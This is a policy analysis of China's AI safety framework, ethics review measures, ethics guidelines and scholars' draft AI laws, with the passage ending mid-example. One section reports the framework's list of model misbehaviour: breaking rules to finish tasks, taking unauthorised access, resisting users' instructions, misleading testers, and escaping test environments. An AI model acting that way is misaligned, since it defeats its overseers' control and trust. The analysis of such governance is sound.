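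TC260 kept weapons among the real-world threats and described them in more detail. It now acknowledged that developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that search tools attached to a model can help extremists find more. It called this a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". The phrase is confusing, because it refers to losing control of information that human terrorists could use. Version 1.0 already included one of the remedies, keeping sensitive material about such weapons out of the training data.

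The larger change was to the principles. TC260 added one on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and an appendix that puts human control first. Under the appendix, people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and operators should have "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the attention to extreme risks among the most important updates. Sheehan and Singer quote him as saying that it brought existential risks into policy considerations.

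According to Jiang, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the new category went beyond familiar topics such as harmful content, and brought social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival into AI 安全. Wang thus treated jobs and survival as parts of a single expansion of the subject beyond content control. He did not choose between them, though an American might have expected him to. He was writing a commentary for the CAC's own website, where he was unlikely to complain that the drafters had given either one too much room.

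According to China Daily, a CNCERT/CC official also grouped safety with ethics, saying that version 2.0 deepened consensus on AI "safety, ethics and governance".

### From future possibility to present fault

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reflects how much changed in the following year. It says that models can plan long tasks and remember more, that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that automated cyberattacks have become far more capable. It adds that AI shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which systems help to build better versions of themselves. Whether the speed and direction of this development will outrun human foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance", in a literal translation.

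The principles now include work on internationally agreed norms for catastrophic risks (灾难性风险). In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development. In the same paragraphs, TC260 still calls innovation the first priority and recommends regulatory "sandboxes", controlled trials in which companies may make mistakes and correct them.

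TC260 kept the three categories, although its English table of contents translates 衍生 as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. It still classifies escape from human control as a derivative risk, and the introduction to the list mentions it in the same sentence as effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethical norms (伦理规范).

A large part of the problem now also counts as an inherent risk. Under "model safety risks", TC260 lists behaviour that departs from expectations, alongside hallucinations and attacks by hackers. A model may break rules to finish its task, take access that nobody gave it, resist its users' instructions, or mislead the people who test it. A box in the text refers to industry reports of such cases, including models that got out of a test environment and into real outside systems. The next group, on algorithms, includes bias and discrimination.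 The two dangers therefore appear next to each other again, as they did in 2024, but this time in the section on technical faults.

| Version | Loss of human control | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Application risk, under "Ethical risks" | Inherent risk of algorithms and data; also an application risk, under "Ethical risks" |
| 2.0 (2025) | Derivative risk, with job losses, resource use and emotional dependence | Amplified bias joins the derivative risks |
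| 3.0 (2026) | Escape from control is a derivative risk; unexpected model behaviour is an inherent risk | Inherent risk of algorithms and data |

The split helps clarify the ambiguous word 失控 (loss of control). *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a centre for security and strategy at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese writers had no established definition of the word for AI. It distinguished between a thing no longer working according to the rules or its users' wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. The inherent entry in version 3.0 is close to the first meaning, and the derivative entry is close to the second. TC260 also uses 失控 for a single robot that goes wrong in an automated warehouse, so a count of the word would mix industrial accidents with the end of human authority.

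The drafters probably moved part of the problem because there was now evidence of it. Engineers can reproduce a model's misbehaviour in a test, measure it and try to train it away, as they can with bias, but they could do none of this with the self-aware machine of version 1.0. This explanation is an inference from the text and the cases it reports. It suggests that the categories depend more on the state of the technology than on any agreement between two schools of thought.

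The model safety entry on unreliable safety mechanisms mixes the concerns of the two English-speaking camps. The first cause TC260 gives is inadequate alignment during training, a standard worry of the safety camp. TC260 then objects that companies with closed models design the safeguards on their own, by rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users can't adjust. The ethics camp makes similar complaints about corporate power. TC260 adds that anyone who downloads an open model may be able to remove the safeguards.

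Two technologies, agents and embodied AI (具身智能), have their own groups of application risks. Agents may misuse permissions, misunderstand an instruction, call on a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or store false memories. Embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines controlled by AI, may misread its surroundings, injure people, or spread one machine's failure through a whole fleet. The entry on robots that live and work closely with people also covers emotional manipulation, unclear liability and a lack of ethical rules. Wen says agents get attention because what they do in virtual space now has consequences in the real world, whereas the earlier internet mostly carried information from the real world into virtual space.

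An appendix of about nine pages, out of 48 in the Chinese text, then sets out how to manage the risks of agents. The review *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) singles out this dedicated scheme for agents when it compares version 3.0 with other countries' and companies' frameworks.

Among the inherent risks, under computing infrastructure, TC260 also lists "certain countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. The entry has been there since version 1.0. Because it concerns foreign governments' trade policy, the category can't be purely technical. The entry belongs there because 安全 includes national security, and because Chinese developers depend on hardware that Washington restricts. Neither English-speaking camp would list this risk, but the CAC and its colleagues consider it as much a part of AI 安全 as a biased algorithm.

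### Grading a risk

Regulators can use a list to identify risks, but not to decide which to deal with first. In version 1.0, TC260 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and registering those whose computing and reasoning power passed a threshold. Version 2.0 introduced a method for grading risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and on what scale, and version 3.0 keeps these three factors. SESEC gives the five resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

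Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft appointment reminders, and a receptionist reads each one before sending it. The system decides nothing, a mistake might mean a wasted journey for a patient, and only one hospital is involved, so the risk is low on all three factors. Now suppose a company turns the same model into an agent that adjusts prescriptions without asking, and sells it to two thousand hospitals. The system plans and acts by itself, its mistakes can kill, and the same fault would occur in hospitals across the country. This risk would be at or near the top of the scale, and its exact level would depend on the thresholds that health regulators adopt. Sheehan and Singer find the method rather general and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that each sector's regulator is meant to adapt it.

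The method scores present harms and catastrophic risks on the same three factors, intelligence, use and scale, and gives neither kind of risk priority. Hiring software that rejects older applicants would score low on intelligence, but high on use and scale if every large employer bought it. An experimental model used only inside a laboratory would score high on intelligence and low on scale, even if its developers feared losing control of it. Because two of the three factors concern deployment, the method seems to give more weight to the harms of widely used products. A regulator could correct for this by letting one very high score decide the risk level.

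*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR, presents matching measures to each grade as a main aim of version 3.0. Companies should build 安全 into every stage from design to withdrawal, while the government focuses on rules, standards and monitoring. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

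Much of that system doesn't exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the broadcaster that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. He also wanted better tools for problems that involve both data security and personal information. His examples come from cybersecurity and data protection, his agency's traditional work, and he did not mention jobs, discrimination or escape from human control. A few sentences in a news report can't establish the agency's priorities, but they suggest that the people who carry out the Framework will start with the parts they know.

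### Whether a shared list means shared priorities

Sheehan and Singer say a key question is how the Communist Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. In their view, control over politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, while data privacy, discrimination and effects on labour have been secondary. They didn't expect this to change, though they read the new attention to open models, weapons and loss of control as a real attempt to prepare for large-scale dangers.

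*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who likewise found that all the binding rules emphasize content safety. Catastrophic risk had entered Chinese policy only recently and through documents without legal force, of which the Framework is the leading example.

The pre-release test for chatbots is further evidence of this, since its numbered risks cover political content and discrimination at length but omit weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. By this measure, Chinese regulation gives much more weight to the concerns of the English-speaking ethics camp than to those of the safety camp, and it gives political content at least as much weight as the ethics concerns. The Framework's principles alone would suggest the opposite order, because they refer to catastrophe and human survival.

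Ranking the risks by the space they get in version 3.0 suggests yet another order. Application risks fill about six pages of the Chinese text, while derivative risks, which include both damage to ethical norms and escape from human control, fill about two. Page counts are a crude measure, and the appendix on agents adds a good deal on how to keep AI under control. Still, cybersecurity, data and the misuse of products take up more of the document than either of the topics the American camps quarrel over, as one would expect from a cybersecurity committee.

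Broad lists of risks also appear outside China. The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, a scheme close to TC260's, even though separate safety and ethics camps do exist in the English-speaking world. People who disagree about which risks matter most can sign the same list if it includes the risks each of them cares about. A list makes that disagreement easy to avoid, because adding a risk takes only another paragraph and doesn't require cutting the others.

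The Framework is better evidence for a narrower claim, that at least in this official setting, an expert can raise one danger without belittling the other. In English, some critics treat loss of control as a distraction from discrimination, and would object to any official document that gave the two equal standing. TC260's drafters listed them together, as ethical risks in 2024 and as technical risks in 2026, and the experts whom the CAC and the state press invited to comment took the combination for granted. The Framework has no budget, so it doesn't show whether the same experts would stay so agreeable if they had to divide one. The standards that follow from it will be a harder test, because their drafters have to decide how many test questions each risk deserves.

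## Ethics principles, review committees and the ministries behind them

The Ministry of Science and Technology, and later MIIT, built their own review procedure under the heading of 伦理, with application forms, committees and deadlines. Neither ministry is on the Framework's list of organisers. The procedure began in medicine, and officials later extended it to software.

### From gene-edited babies to robots

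In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos to protect the children from HIV, and that a woman had given birth to twin girls. Chinese hospitals already had ethics committees, but provincial investigators found that he had got past them with a forged ethics review certificate. A Shenzhen court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

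The following July, a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. The scandal was the obvious prompt, but the new committee's remit covered all of science. It has subcommittees for the life sciences, medicine and AI, so official AI ethics in China developed alongside oversight of embryo research. The Chinese experts on these committees were working on the state's behalf from the start, whereas some of the best-known American AI ethicists made their names by criticising technology companies.

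The medical subcommittee's August 2026 guidelines on AI in medical imaging set out six principles, which Liu Yin (2026) lists in *从原则倡导到精细指导*: human well-being, fairness, respect for human agency, privacy and data security, being "safe and controllable" (安全可控), and transparency. Under the guidelines, developers should test algorithms on different machines, in different hospitals and on different groups of patients, check for bias at every stage from data collection to evaluation, and irreversibly anonymise patient data. Qu Jingjing of the Shanghai AI Laboratory told Liu that making 安全可控 an ethical principle meant managing risks before, during and after use. Her laboratory also co-wrote the 2025 risk management framework for the most capable models. Ethics guidelines for the development of intelligent robots followed, as Xinhua reported on 1 December 2026 in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*.

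### Principles without penalties

China's first national AI principles came from a different group, the expert committee on AI governance that Xue Lan chairs. The government had set it up to strengthen research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI. In June 2019 the committee published *新一代人工智能治理原则*, which lists eight principles for "responsible" AI: harmony, fairness, inclusive sharing, respect for privacy, 安全可控 (safety and control), shared responsibility, open cooperation and agile governance.

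The same committee issued ethical norms in September 2021. The fourth of the six basic norms, in the Chinese text, gives people the right to refuse an AI service and to leave an interaction or stop a system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. English-speaking safety researchers have long worried that an advanced system might resist being switched off. The committee made the right to stop a system an ethical norm but didn't discuss that possibility. Under the sixth norm, people should neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks.

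The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that the committee did not specify how the norms would be enforced or how violations would be punished.

In March 2022, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued a more authoritative document, covering the ethics of all science and technology, which CSET translated into English as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The two offices set out five principles: promoting human well-being, respecting the right to life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness. They also named the life sciences, medicine and AI as the fields most in need of legislation.

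In September 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies turned this into a procedure by issuing *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the trial measures for ethics review. The nine included MIIT, the health, education and agriculture ministries, the main academies and the military's science and technology commission, but not the CAC.

### The AI measures of 2026

MIIT then led the writing of a version for AI. It held a consultation on the draft from 7 August to 22 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This time the CAC's office was involved. CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, lists the office second among the draft's authors, after MIIT. The final text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), is dated 20 March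 2026 and took effect that day. (Sheehan's guide to Chinese AI policy puts the final version in 2025, the year of the draft.) Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls it a "trial guideline", which makes it sound more optional than it is.

The AI ethics measures probably have the same modest legal rank as the 2023 measures, since both have the same kind of document number. The science ministry files the 2023 measures among its "normative documents" (规范性文件), a step below departmental rules such as the CAC's measures on generative AI. Ministries can use normative documents to impose duties but not to create new fines. That would explain Article 32, under which officials punish violations by applying other statutes: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the law on scientific progress. The CAC helps enforce the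 first three.

### A review, step by step

The measures apply to AI research and development that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They would clearly cover a company developing software for driverless lorries on public roads.

The company first needs a committee. The new rules refer back to the 2023 measures, which require one only where research touches ethically sensitive areas, although Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes this as a duty on every university, research institution and company that develops AI. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organisation without a committee, or with one that isn't up to the job, can use an outside "service centre" that local or national authorities have set up. A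 developer with no employer must use one of these centres.

The project leader then applies. The file includes the research plan, the source of the money, the algorithms, where the data come from, how the team will test the system and who will use it. It also needs a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed pledge to respect ethics and research integrity. If the risks are no greater than those of everyday life, two committee members can handle the case, but any objection or disagreement between them sends it to a full meeting. The lorry would go straight there. At least five members must attend, with each kind of expert present, and they concentrate on six matters:

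- Well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: how the team chose its training data, and what it has done to prevent bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), a phrase for software that squeezes workers.
- Control and trustworthiness: whether the system copes with open environments and extreme situations, whether users can control it and step in, and whether there is a plan for emergencies.
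- Transparency: whether the developers disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks.
- Traceability: whether logs record what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the team protects personal data throughout.

In the English-language debate, the third item would go to safety specialists, and the second and sixth to ethicists. Here the same small committee judges all of them. But it reviews one lorry at a time, and never has to decide whether fairness or control should get more of the country's research money.

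The committee has 30 days to approve the project, send it back for revision or refuse it, and can extend the deadline in complicated cases. When it refuses a project or wants changes, it has to give reasons or suggest revisions. The measures let the applicant appeal within three working days, but only to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it decides again within seven working days. Geopolitechs translates the second option, 修改后再审, as "approval after modification", but the Chinese means that the committee reviews the revised project again before deciding whether to approve it.

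Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts, after the committee's initial approval:

1. Systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
2. Algorithms and applications that can mobilise the public or steer social attitudes.
3. Highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The lorry falls into the third group. A private company applies to its provincial authorities, and a central state-owned enterprise applies to the ministry responsible for it. The expert panel has another 30 days to check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and the committee then makes its final decision in line with the panel's view. The company waits about two months in total if nothing goes wrong.

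After approving a project, the committee reviews it again at least once a year, or every six months if it is a listed project, and can suspend or end it if its risks have changed. In a public emergency, such as an epidemic, the committee has 72 hours to complete the whole review. If the project is listed, it has 36 hours before handing it to the experts.

### Which AI systems the reviewers see

Article 26 lets a developer skip the expert review where another agency already registers or licenses the technology and checks its ethics as part of the process. This could exempt a large chatbot, which would otherwise seem to belong in the second group because it can influence public opinion. The article mentions synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, all of which are subject to the CAC's registration system. In an official explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*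 (2026), MIIT's science and technology department presents the exemption as a way to spare companies paperwork. The exemption also means that some of the ethics system's most politically sensitive cases can go to the CAC instead.

Ethics review starts at the research and development stage, whereas the CAC's rules on generative AI cover only services for the public. A laboratory that trains a powerful model purely for internal use could therefore need an ethics committee's approval but not the CAC's. This makes ethics review relevant to anyone worried about dangerous behaviour before release, which the CAC's rules don't cover.

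A committee may not know what to do with such a model. None of the three listed groups covers systems that help with biological weapons, copy themselves or deceive their testers. The third comes closest, but it depends on the setting where a system is used, and a general-purpose model in a laboratory has no particular setting. A committee could still ask about these dangers under "control and trustworthiness" if its members thought to do so.

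### How well the committees work

There is little public evidence of how well the committees work. Organisations must register their committees on a national platform and file annual reports there, which the ministries share with each other, but the measures don't require anyone to publish the reports. Without figures on how many projects committees refuse or send back, outsiders can't tell whether a committee is demanding or approves everything.

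The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. MIIT's department writes that AI companies lack technical methods for handling ethics, that standards are incomplete and that tools are scarce. A ministry promoting its own new rules has little reason to exaggerate these problems, so the admission deserves some weight. In May 2026, seven weeks after the measures took effect, the ministry started a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI industry zones. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the programme is meant to explore practical ways of carrying out reviews, so officials were evidently still working out how to run the compulsory system.

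The design also has a weakness, because most committees review the work of the organisation that set them up. The measures call for independence, with staff, offices and money to support it, but a committee that blocked a company's main product would be going against the company that funds it. The outside experts offer some protection, but they review only the listed projects, and only after a committee has approved them. Lax review is therefore likely, though this doesn't prove that it happens.

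### One sentence in the Cybersecurity Law

Ethics also has a small place in a national statute. Under Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, "improves ethical norms for artificial intelligence", strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and 安全 supervision, and promotes the technology's use and healthy development. This wording is from *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, Cowhig's (2026) translation of an essay by the law scholar Zou Xuegeng. Zou reads the article as showing that the legislature treats AI neither as merely a danger to contain nor as a field exempt from regulation.

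The sentence gives the state tasks but gives companies no specific duty, so a firm can't break it by neglecting ethics. The legislature put ethical norms and risk monitoring side by side, in a law whose chief enforcer is the CAC, without specifying which ministry should handle each. This pairing is limited evidence, since the same sentence also covers computing power.

### The Ethics-Safety Guidelines

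TC260 had already combined the two words in January 2021, when it issued a guide to preventing 伦理安全风险, which the English summary from SESEC (2021) calls "ethical security risks". These included harm to social values, violations of individual rights, unfairness and blurred responsibility. A much broader successor, the "Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0", appeared on 19 May 2026.

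TC260 released the Guidelines at a conference on "internet civilisation" in Nanning. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) lists Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and the China Electronics Standardization Institute among the drafters. The last is an institute under MIIT, so people from the ministry in charge of AI ethics helped write an ethics document for the CAC's standards committee.

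Most of the nine principles were old. The first seven match the seven in MIIT's measures, in the same order, and MIIT's seven combine the five principles of 2022 with two norms from 2021. The last two of the nine go back to 2019.

| Principle in the Guidelines | Earlier official texts with a close match |
|---|---|
| 1. Human well-being | 2021 norms, 2022 opinions, 2026 measures |
| 2. Respect for the right to life | 2022 opinions, 2026 measures |
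| 3. Fairness | 2019 principles, 2021 norms, 2022 opinions, 2026 measures |
| 4. Reasonable control of risk | 2022 opinions, 2026 measures |
| 5. Openness and transparency | 2022 opinions, 2026 measures |
| 6. Privacy and security | 2019 principles, 2021 norms, 2026 measures |
| 7. Control and trustworthiness | 2019 principles, 2021 norms, 2026 measures |
| 8. Agile, cooperative governance | 2019 principles, 2021 norms |
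| 9. Inclusive sharing of benefits | 2019 principles |

A committee of cybersecurity specialists took its ethics principles almost entirely from the science and industry ministries. This suggests that the drafters did not belong to a rival school, since they had every chance to write a different list. But they may also have copied because reusing an approved formula took the least effort and carried no risk.

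The Guidelines also name six ways AI can cause ethical harm. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) lists the challenge to human dominance first, followed by public order, people's perceptions and values, discrimination and polarisation, life and basic rights, and the environment. The April draft had five categories, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026). Human control comes first among the harms but seventh among the principles, so the order of a list is not a reliable guide to priorities. According to another summary, SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), national interest and social order have the highest priority and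 individual well-being comes after them, although well-being is the first principle.

The Guidelines advise developers to be extremely cautious, keep their systems traceable and not chase performance scores alone. Companies that run services should let people opt out, collect as little data as possible and be able to intervene in an emergency. Users should treat AI as "a tool to assist real life" and not rely on it as a substitute for other people. Everyone should at least keep humans in control, prevent the misuse of data and look after vulnerable groups. The Guidelines also address unfair algorithmic pricing and recommendations that dull people's thinking.

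*Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a briefing by the lawyer Li, describes human oversight as "compulsory" in high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. SESEC's account is more accurate on this point, because the Guidelines create no new rules and TC260 itself presents them as a reference document.

The drafters use human control to mean that people keep the power to judge, supervise, intervene and correct at key stages, so that AI doesn't replace too much human decision-making. A bank that lets software reject every loan application without a human check would violate this, even if the software is far from superintelligent. Zhang Linghan, the law professor who also interpreted the amended Cybersecurity Law, told Jiang and Shi that human leadership must not be weakened, and she praised the attention to energy use. Concern about AI replacing human judgment differs from the fear that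 a model will escape its operators. But both call for someone who can stop the machine, and much of the apparent agreement between 伦理 and 安全 on "control" comes from that shared remedy.

### Ministries or communities

On paper, the state divides ethics work from 安全 work. The 2026 measures put the science ministry in charge of coordinating ethics supervision across all fields, and MIIT, with other departments, in charge of AI ethics. TC260 wrote the Framework under the CAC's guidance. Ethics officials register committees, while the CAC registers algorithms and models. Ethics review starts with a research project, and a 安全 assessment starts with a service being prepared for public release.

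A split between schools of thought probably doesn't explain this, because the documents on each side mostly include the other side's worries. In April 2025 a research institute under MIIT published *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), which sorts the ethical risks of AI into five types: violations of rights, discrimination, social harm, unclear responsibility and loss of control (失控). Wang Jing (2026) argues in *防风险，AI要有伦理边界* that the more autonomous AI becomes, the more carefully people must treat its ethical risks. The article appeared in *Banyuetan*, a magazine that Xinhua runs for the Party's propaganda department. A Fudan University institute for technology ethics co-published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), a report on the risks of superintelligence and the ethical response to them. One of the report's expert advisers was Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the MIIT institute that helped to draft the Guidelines.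 He had spoken about lost jobs and emotional dependence at the launch of the Guidelines.

MIIT has also moved into 安全 testing. In July 2026 one of its research centres began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for generative AI (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's 2024 test for chatbots, so the centre probably borrowed the CAC side's list. This overlap requires more work than a shared set of principles, because someone has to write and score the questions.

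In its foreign policy, at least, MIIT seems, however, to keep ethics closer to the usual English meaning. Four days after the benchmark notice, an action plan on international AI ethics governance, drawn up under the guidance of MIIT and other parties, was released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes calls for graded risk control throughout an AI system's life, and for sharing technology that explains decisions, protects privacy and reduces bias. MIIT also promised to protect women, children, older people and people with disabilities, and to help developing countries. The graded risk control sounds like the Framework, but Xinhua mentions neither weapons nor loss of control, and an American ethicist would recognise most of the agenda.

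Agreement among experts is one possible explanation for these overlaps, and competition between ministries is another. A ministry that wants a larger role in AI policy has good reason to claim both safety and ethics. MIIT's research centre justified its benchmark by arguing that current frameworks don't meet the needs of safety governance, which is unlikely to have pleased the agency responsible for the best-known framework. TC260's ethics guidelines came two months after MIIT's measures and could be a similar move in the other direction. Such a contest would be very different from the American quarrel, because the two bureaucracies would be competing to work on both safety and ethics.

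The people named in these documents are a small elite of professors, institute directors and company executives. The review system also depends on thousands of less prominent people in hospitals, universities and firms, many of whom learned ethics review from medical research. These reviewers may never have read TC260's Framework, and the engineers who test chatbots for the CAC may never have sat on an ethics committee. If there is a gap between safety and ethics communities in China, it could well be between these reviewers and engineers, and result from a lack of contact rather than disagreement.

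## Scholars' draft AI laws

The ministries can regulate ethics and 安全 in separate documents, but a general AI law has to cover both and specify which agency enforces which part. The Chinese legislature hasn't published a draft of such a law, but two groups of legal scholars have published drafts that set out duties, regulators and penalties.

### Why scholars write whole bills

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). A team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, published the first version of its Model AI Law (人工智能示范法) in August 2023. A second team published the Scholars' Proposal (人工智能法（学者建议稿）) in March 2024.

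Neither text has legal force. Trivium China's *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023) pointed out at once that policymakers had not written the CASS draft. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, called the draft the first step in a long and complicated process and advised readers to focus mainly on its structure and the risks it addressed.

A complete bill still has advantages over an essay. Its drafter has to specify details that an essay recommending "accountability" can omit, such as who pays, the size of the fine and the office that collects it. Other lawyers can then criticize a particular clause. The drafters also wanted foreign readers. The CASS team posted a multilingual edition of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) as a contribution to comparative debate and a possible guide for companies. Zhang Linghan, listed first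 on the Scholars' Proposal, told Global Times that her group's draft showed China's position on AI governance to the world.

### The two teams

The Model Law came out of a CASS research project on AI ethics review, according to the title page in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhou Hui, a law scholar at CASS, led the work. By the second version, the drafters came from 20 universities and academies and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The team released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists thirty drafters.

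A second, smaller team wrote *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The team consisted of six legal academics from six universities and Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at CAICT, the think tank under MIIT. No name appears on both teams' lists.

Neither team is clearly an ethics group or a safety group. A project on ethics review produced the Model Law, but the law's best-known feature is a licensing system for risky AI. Concordia AI, which works on frontier risk, organised the English translation of the law's first version. Hong Yanqing, the law professor who welcomed the second AI Safety Governance Framework's attention to extreme risks, is one of the thirty drafters of version 3.0.

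### The duties in each draft

The Scholars' Proposal has 96 articles. Article 3, an ethics principle, requires AI to respect freedom and dignity, and requires everyone who develops, provides or uses it to control its ethical risks. Article 5 forbids unreasonable differential treatment. Article 32 directs developers and providers to avoid discrimination by gender, faith, region, age, ethnicity or economic capacity. The proposal does not require companies to set up ethics committees. It leaves ethics review to other rules and has a national coordinating body write the details (Article 58).

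Ethics returns in Article 42, on 安全 risk assessment, which every developer and provider must carry out before offering a product. The assessment has four parts:

1. whether the product may be biased or discriminatory;
2. how it affects the public interest, individual rights and 安全;
3. whether the ethics review that the law requires has taken place;
4. whether the protective measures are lawful, effective and in proportion to the risk.

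Bias comes first in a 安全 assessment, and the ethics review is one item on the assessment's checklist. The company must keep the report for at least three years. If a major incident happens later, Article 43 requires the company to act immediately and tell the authorities promptly. A licence is needed only where another law or administrative regulation requires one (Article 49).

Articles 50 to 57 add duties for "critical AI". This covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on rights such as life, freedom and dignity, and foundation models (large models on which others build products) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The drafters gave no figures for that level. Developers and providers of critical AI must have a dedicated 安全 unit and a named person in charge. They must also repeat the risk assessment every year, tell users about the risks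 they find, and prepare an emergency plan that may include switching the system off.

Article 77 requires developers of 通用人工智能 to make it safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means", assess it regularly and report the results. Value alignment is a central topic for English-speaking safety researchers. 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine with human-like abilities, or general-purpose AI. Article 94 defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields, a definition that might include present-day chatbots. The translator at CSET preferred "general AI" for this reason, although the English heading of Article 77 says "AGI". Whether the alignment duty applies to products already on sale or to a machine that may never exist depends on which meaning is chosen. The drafters placed the article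 in a chapter on special uses of AI, straight after social credit scoring.

Article 95, however, would exempt AI research and free and open-source AI from the law. Read literally, the exemption would free a company that releases its model as free and open-source from both the duty to align it and the duty to prevent discrimination. The exemption had become much more important by July 2026, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had released open-source models with around a trillion parameters, as IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported.

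The Model Law relies more on permission in advance. It centres on a negative list. Companies need a licence for activities on the list and only have to register the others. According to Legal 500, the CASS team also proposed a dedicated AI regulator and separate obligations for foundation models. An abstract of Webster's forum says that these obligations included social responsibility reports in the first version, and that the draft also called for human control.

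In version 3.0, the team extended ethics review to the whole life of a system, from development to use. In the Legal Daily newspaper article *智能向善的新解法*, Yang Xingfang (2025) names this as one of the main new features, along with regular checks on whether policy still suits the technology. Zhou Hui and colleagues also mention protection for whistleblowers, rights for end users, tax incentives for smaller firms and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI. They don't mention general AI or value alignment in their summary.

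| | Scholars' Proposal (March 2024) | Model AI Law 3.0 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Art. 3: ethics principle. Art. 42: check that ethics review has taken place | Ethics review throughout a system's life |
| Discrimination and individual rights | Arts 5 and 32: fairness. Art. 35: explanation and human review. Art. 37: workers | Clauses on end users' rights |
| Risk assessment | Art. 42: before release. Art. 54: yearly for critical AI | Third-party evaluation, as a form of support for smaller firms |
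| Reporting problems | Art. 43: major incidents. Art. 55: disclosure of risks | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Permission | Art. 49: only where other laws require a licence. Art. 53: registration of critical AI | Licences for activities on a negative list, registration for others |
| Foundation models | Art. 50: critical AI if large enough. Art. 90: contracts and shared liability | Separate duties |
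| General AI | Art. 77: value alignment, regular assessment, reporting | Absent from the drafters' summary |
| Open source | Art. 95: exempt if free | Incentives and governance rules |
| Regulator | Arts 58–59: existing departments under a coordinating body | A dedicated AI regulator |

### One model and one rejected applicant

Suppose a company sells access to a powerful general model. A recruitment firm builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses the tool to reject a 52-year-old accountant without anyone reading her application.

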